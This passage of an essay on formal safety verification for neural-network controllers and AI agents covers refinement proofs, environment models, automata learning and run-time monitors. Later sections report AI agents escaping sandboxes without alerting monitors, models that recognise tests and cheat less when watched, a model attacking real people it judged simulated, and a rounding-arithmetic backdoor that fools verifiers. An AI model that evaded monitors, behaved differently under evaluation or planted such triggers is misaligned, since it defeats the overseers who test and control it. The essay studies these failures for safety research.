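The second form avoids the problem of growing tolerances. If the code on the chip stays within δ of the network I, then Approx(δ, I) includes everything the code does, so the code refines S itself, with no added tolerance. In this form, the physics also determines how much error is acceptable. In the Segway study, by contrast, ε = 0.085 measures how closely the network imitates its model, and nobody has shown that a Segway can tolerate an error of that size.

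| | Attala and colleagues | VerSAILLE and its 2025 extension |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | the output of a conventional controller | every action the envelope allows |
| Error in the output | loosens the specification by ε | ignored in 2024; since 2025 the network must stay safe despite errors up to δ |
| Physical system | not modelled | safe for unlimited time, if the equations of motion are right |
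| Interaction with other software | order of events and refusals | one decision at a time |
| Largest network | 2 neurons | 270 ReLUs |

For a safety certificate, VerSAILLE's guarantee is more valuable than the process model's. The process model has an advantage when the network is one component among many, because it can also show that the network produces an output when other components need one.

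### Finding envelopes and verifying larger networks

VerSAILLE needs envelopes, and several projects are trying to produce them with less effort. *CESAR* automatically computes the conditions for each action once an engineer has supplied the possible actions, the equations of motion and the safety requirement. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses a language model to propose a safe strategy in plain steps, such as when to switch from one mode to another, and then translates the steps into formal constraints. *Vancomycert* (2026) applies the approach to a neural controller that delivers a drug. It had no existing envelope, so its invariant proof starts from the equations for how the drug moves through and affects the body.

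The size of the network is harder to change. Teuber and colleagues used 270 ReLUs, compared with about 100 in other work on properties that must hold for all inputs and 30 in earlier proofs of safety for unlimited time. The 2025 extension used networks with 256 and 270 ReLUs. Prebet and colleagues cut their second highway network to two layers of 16 neurons, partly because verification time grows exponentially.

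Other solvers handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but they solve an easier problem, which is to prove that a network's output stays the same for all inputs very close to a given one. Such a proof could establish that the robot at the crossing waits whenever its camera image is almost identical to one particular photograph of a car. Refinement requires the robot to wait for every image of an occupied road, and a network that takes camera images has thousands of inputs, while the cruise-control network has two. Refinement also requires a formula that separates images of occupied roads from all others, which nobody knows how to write. The networks in the existing refinement proofs don't need such a formula because their inputs are distances and speeds that something else has already measured.

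## From the checked model to the deployed policy

The networks in these proofs receive distances and speeds from other devices, and the proofs take it for granted that those devices work. Every refinement proof needs assumptions like this one, because a checker examines mathematical models, while the people who rely on its verdict care about a machine on a real road. The argument that connects the two has four premises:

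1. The specification S forbids everything that would be unsafe.
2. The environment model allows everything that can happen around the robot.
3. The policy model allows everything that the deployed policy can do.
4. The checker reported that the two models together refine S, and the report is correct.

The conclusion is that the deployed robot is safe. To see why it follows, let D be the real robot in its real surroundings, I the combined model, and Unsafe the set of all traces that we want to rule out. If each model allows everything that can really happen, so does their combination, and

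traces(D) ⊆ traces(I) ⊆ traces(S) and traces(S) ∩ Unsafe = ∅

No trace of D is therefore unsafe. The models must allow everything that really happens. They may also allow more, which at worst makes a safe robot fail the check.

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts its conclusion must doubt at least one of its four premises. Small doubts about the premises add up. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the argument guarantees only 80% confidence in the robot.

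### Writing down what "safe" means

A refinement check takes S as given, so it can't detect a mistake in S like the one that let the robot go in front of bicycles. A careful reader can find such mistakes in the rule for a crossing, but for a general-purpose system it may be unclear how to write the rule at all. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that argues for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, gives the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

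The usual reply is to write narrower rules. Engineers already do this for collision avoidance and medical devices. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification for automated medical research could limit how dangerous the resulting molecules may be. They rank specifications from 0 (none) to 7 (everything humans want, in every context). Handwritten rules for limited properties, such as the crossing rule, are at level 3. A narrow rule is enough only if it excludes every harm that matters, and someone has to argue for that separately from the proof.

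Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely. A learner can always gain more from a reward that has no upper limit, whereas a robot has nothing further to gain once it obeys the crossing rule.

### What the environment model leaves out

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which language models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. An environment model based on those instructions would have contained no step that reached a real company's server, so a correct proof using it could have failed to rule out any of the four incidents.

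The mistake was also hard to trace. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of runs that might have had internet access, but this selection left out the ones containing the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity.

One remedy is to make the model allow more behaviours. Dalrymple and colleagues propose describing people by a set of possible behaviours, without assigning them probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for every behaviour in the set. But if the model of the road lets a car appear directly in front of a moving robot, crossing is never safe, and only Policy B, which always waits, will pass. The modeller therefore has to exclude some events, for instance by assuming a top speed for cars, and any such assumption may be false.

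Another remedy is to estimate how often the model is wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is only about 0.37. The formula also requires a trustworthy value of ε, and past data may not provide one. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

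A robot can also monitor the assumptions as it runs and stop when it observes something the model rules out, which helps if there is still time to stop.

### The test hypothesis

Engineers who have a network's parameters can build the policy model directly. The buyer of a finished robot usually can't, so they have to test the robot and rely on the test hypothesis, which is the assumption that the real system behaves like some model of an agreed kind. The tests prove more when this assumption rules out more of the ways the system could behave.

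Jöbstl's method starts from a list of mutants, which are versions of the original model with small changes, and turns each one that fails the refinement check into a test. The test detects whether someone has implemented that mutant. Such tests would be enough to certify a deterministic robot if we assume that it behaves like either the original model or one of those mutants. But such a list is a poor guide to what training might produce.

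A more common assumption is that the system is deterministic. *Learning from the Test* (2026) presents a method for testing reinforcement learning agents without access to their internals. The method assumes that both the policy and its environment are deterministic, so one run is enough for each test. This assumption fails if the policy samples its actions or if the environment is unpredictable, as road traffic can be.

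Even if a system is deterministic, passing a finite set of tests does not prove that it meets its specification. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, explains that a system may pass every test of length n and still fail one of length n + 1. Whether the system meets its specification becomes decidable if the tester knows an upper bound on its number of states. That bound must hold for the real system, including its faults. The robot with a fixed seed that first goes in front of a car at its 412th visit has more than 400 states, although its specification has three.

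### Learning a model from behaviour

Automata learning builds a transition system from a system's outputs on chosen inputs. The best-known algorithm is Dana Angluin's L*, and a reader can work through it by hand for the cautious robot that goes only after two clear readings in a row. The learner restarts the robot, feeds it some readings, and records its response to one more reading.

| Readings so far | Answer to "clear" | Answer to "occupied" | State |
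|---|---|---|---|
| none | wait | wait | 0 |
| clear | go | wait | 1 |
| occupied | wait | wait | 0 |
| clear, clear | go | wait | 1 |
| clear, occupied | wait | wait | 0 |

Rows with the same answers become one state, which gives two states here. The table also determines the steps between them. From state 0, for example, a clear reading leads to state 1 and an occupied reading leads back to state 0.

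The learner must then check whether this model matches the robot. In theory, a teacher who knows the answer either confirms the model or supplies a sequence on which the two differ. In practice, the learner runs more tests. If one reveals a difference, the learner extends the table and builds a larger model.

The W-method makes this last step rigorous when the maximum number of states is known. Its tests take every step of the learned model, follow each with every sequence of readings up to a certain length, and end with readings that distinguish the model's states. If the cautious robot could have up to 22 states, the method generates about 6.3 million different tests, and each additional state roughly doubles that number.

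Random tests are more practical but prove less. If N random sequences reveal no difference, the calculation used for Policy C gives 95% confidence that the model is wrong on at most about 3/N of all sequences drawn the same way. That fraction can easily include a rare but catastrophic sequence.

### What a check on a learned model proves

If a refinement checker compares the learned model with S and finds a forbidden trace, the tester can feed the same readings to the real robot. If the robot repeats the forbidden behaviour, the fault is real. If it doesn't, the learned model is wrong, and the trace shows the learner where to correct it.

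If the checker finds no counterexample, it has proved that the learned model refines S. The proof applies to the robot only if the model includes everything the robot can do. Learning provides only evidence of this, unless it uses the W-method with a correct limit on the number of states.

The problem is worse for policies that make random choices. A learner that works from recorded runs can miss Policy C's rare lapses, just as a tester can. The learned model would then have no step for going on "occupied", and Policy C would pass a check that it should fail.

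### Learned models of trained agents

Most reinforcement-learning tasks have states made of real numbers, so a recorded run almost never visits the same state twice. Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, developed a method called CASTLE for such tasks:

1. It records 2,500 runs of an agent that someone has already trained.
2. It reduces the states to a few informative features where necessary, and groups similar states into clusters.
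3. It arranges the recorded runs in a tree and merges branching points whose later behaviour is not statistically different. The frequencies of the branches become probabilities, and the result is a Markov decision process.
4. The model checker PRISM computes the policy most likely to succeed in this model. CASTLE tries the policy in the real simulator and uses the new runs to improve the model.

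The learned models are small, and Tappler and colleagues judged their accuracy by how well the computed policies performed in the simulator.

| Task | States recorded | States in the model | Result in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot: swing up a two-part pendulum | 210,000 | 472 | succeeds within 100 steps in 42% of runs, within 130 steps in 82% |
| Lunar Lander: land a spacecraft | 560,000 | 1,122 | lands in 81% of runs |
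| Mountain Car: drive up a steep hill | 300,000 | 363 | average reward of −136, against −110 for the recorded agent |
| Cartpole: balance a pole on a cart | 500,000 | 213 | succeeds in 88% of runs |

The Acrobot and Lunar Lander results depended on features that people had helped to choose. With fully automatic selection, the success rate fell to 4% within 100 steps for Acrobot and to 35% for Lunar Lander.

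The models describe the environment under an agent's control, not the agent's network. They are good enough for planning, but a refinement check needs a model that includes every possible step, as models from predicate abstraction do. CASTLE adds a step only if a recorded run took it, so a crash that never occurred in the recordings is missing from the model, however likely it is on other runs.

The models are more useful for choosing tests. Muškardin used them to compare pairs of agents trained by two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO. For each task, he selected the ten clusters in which the choice of action mattered most. A policy computed from the model steered the system into one of these clusters, and then one of the two agents took over. He ran up to 8,000 tests for each cluster.

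The two Lunar Lander agents had nearly the same average reward, 280 and 283, but their failure rates differed significantly in eight of the ten clusters, and the PPO agent did worse in all eight. Both Cartpole agents had perfect scores in ordinary evaluation but differed in six clusters, where the DQN agent always did worse. Muškardin's procedure stopped as soon as a difference became significant, which raises the false positive rate above the stated 5%, but chance would not usually favour the same agent in all eight Lunar Lander clusters.

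Related work uses similar ideas without trying to certify the agent. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros. into situations close to failure and tests whether they can get out. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) uses learned models to build a shield that keeps an agent away from dangerous actions during training, but the shield can't block a danger that no earlier run has revealed.

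### Rounding attacks and proofs from solvers

The remaining premise is that the checker is correct. It could contain ordinary mistakes, as the flawed antichain algorithm did, but a dishonest supplier could also exploit the difference between exact arithmetic and the arithmetic on a real chip.

The earlier sum s = 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is exactly 1 but can come out as 0. The supplier could add a few neurons that compute s and raise the robot's score for "go" by 20(1 − s). In exact arithmetic this adds nothing, so a verifier would report that the robot waits on every occupied reading. On a chip that computes s as 0, the score would rise by 20 and the robot would go in front of cars. Tests on a machine that adds the numbers in a different order wouldn't reveal the fault. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order and precision of a machine's arithmetic, and every verifier they tested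 was vulnerable.

One can guard against this by bounding the rounding error of the code that will run, as Teuber, Lohar and Beckert did for cruise control. In this example, a correct bound would have to allow for an error of 20 points in the score, so anyone who reads it should notice the problem.

Ordinary mistakes in the solver call for a different defence. When a solver finds a counterexample, anyone can confirm it by running the network. When it reports that none exists, the user has to trust a large program, unless the solver also writes out a proof. Suppose that on one linear piece of a network, the score for "go" minus the score for "wait" is 2d − 3, where d is an input between 0 and 1. A violation would require

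2d − 3 ≥ 0 and 1 − d ≥ 0

Adding twice the second condition to the first gives −1 ≥ 0, which is impossible. The solver only has to record the multipliers, here 1 and 2, and a short separate program can check the sum with exact fractions. A complete proof contains a calculation like this for every piece the solver ruled out, so it can be very long. Marabou, the solver in the Segway study, can produce such proofs.

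These proofs make it unnecessary to trust the solver, but they don't prevent the rounding attack, because they are about the network in exact arithmetic. They also don't show that the engineer chose the right queries. Even if all hundred Segway queries had perfect proofs, the possible gap in their coverage would remain.

### Checking an agent while it runs

Nobody can write down a complete transition system for a language-model agent, because its memory can hold too many different texts and its environment includes websites, users and other organisations' computers. The alternative is to check only the current run.

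A program between the agent and its tools can enforce the specification S using the normalised form of S that refinement checkers use. The program updates the set of possible states of S after each event and refuses any requested action that would make the set empty.

For example, an office agent may read confidential files and send emails, but must not email anyone outside the company after reading a confidential file. S needs two states, one before the agent reads such a file and one after, and the second has no outgoing step labelled "send outside". If the agent reads a salary list and then tries to email a supplier, the program blocks the email.

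If S accepts every event that the program can't block, such as an incoming message, then every trace of the guarded agent is a trace of S, so the agent refines S whatever the language model does. The proof needs no model of the network, and the check takes one small update per action. The program waits for the whole command before checking it, which avoids the difficulty of masking commands token by token as the model writes them.

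The weak point is the translation from actions into events. If the agent can run code, it could write a single script that reads the salary list and emails it. A program that records this as "run code" will let it through, while one that blocks all scripts makes the agent useless for programming. Prebet and colleagues did not have this problem with the monitor that prevented their network's highway crashes, because the network could only brake, idle or accelerate.

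Developers therefore often use less formal monitoring. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced language model reviews another's actions and written reasoning. The reviewer can detect a harmful script that no rule mentions, but it can also miss one.

The institute measured how often this happens by asking models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The version tested had no safeguards, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of its runs in which it refused to try. The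 monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

A formal rule would have blocked every action missing from its list, but not an escape made up of permitted actions whose combined effect nobody had foreseen. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers poorly understand. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

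### Policies that recognise a test

Suppose Policy J behaves like Policy A when its camera shows the test track, and goes regardless of the reading everywhere else. It is deterministic and has few states, so it satisfies the usual test hypotheses. But a learner that works only on the test track will build a model of Policy A, and even a million clean runs there provide no evidence about how Policy J behaves on other roads.

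Language models can now make distinctions of this kind. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. There is some evidence that this can change what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut the share of runs with a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor. These results are tentative and come from a single task. If they hold more widely, a tester who used only openly labelled tests would underestimate the newer model's rate of cheating by a factor of almost five.

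Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 looked inside the model and, in 43% of the transcripts, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, so nobody can use the figure to correct the test results.

The opposite mistake, treating real targets as simulated, is also dangerous. During a security test by the UK institute, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would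 harm real people.

A proof that covers every possible input does not depend on what the policy can recognise. Such a proof would fail for Policy J, because it must also cover inputs from ordinary roads. A run-time check has the same advantage, because it stays in place after the test ends.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues base their argument on this weakness of testing. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. A trigger that someone plants in a network could also be cryptographically hard to detect. For systems above some level of risk, Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to be responsible for demonstrating safety, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants are. Their approach combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces either a proof or a bound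 on the probability of a violation.

AI has been compared with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for seeking a theory of neural networks, but it doesn't show that one is within reach.

The main objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that accurate models are possible. I find this unconvincing, because a safety proof has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works and can choose the part of the world it predicts best. Also, even if a network predicts the world well, it may not be possible to extract a model from it that people can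 audit.

Their stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly. Still, a proof includes only what the modeller wrote down, while a road test includes drunk drivers and broken traffic lights even if nobody thought of them. Because tests tend to miss rare events and proofs tend to miss unmodelled ones, a developer has good reason to use both.

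The existing proofs are a long way from guaranteeing the safety of a general-purpose system. The largest network in the refinement proofs has 270 ReLUs, and in December 2026 AISI wrote that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition also allows a verifier to check what an AI system produces instead of the system itself. Gross's experiments do this on a small scale by checking networks written by language models. The language model does not have to be certified, because only the small network controls anything.
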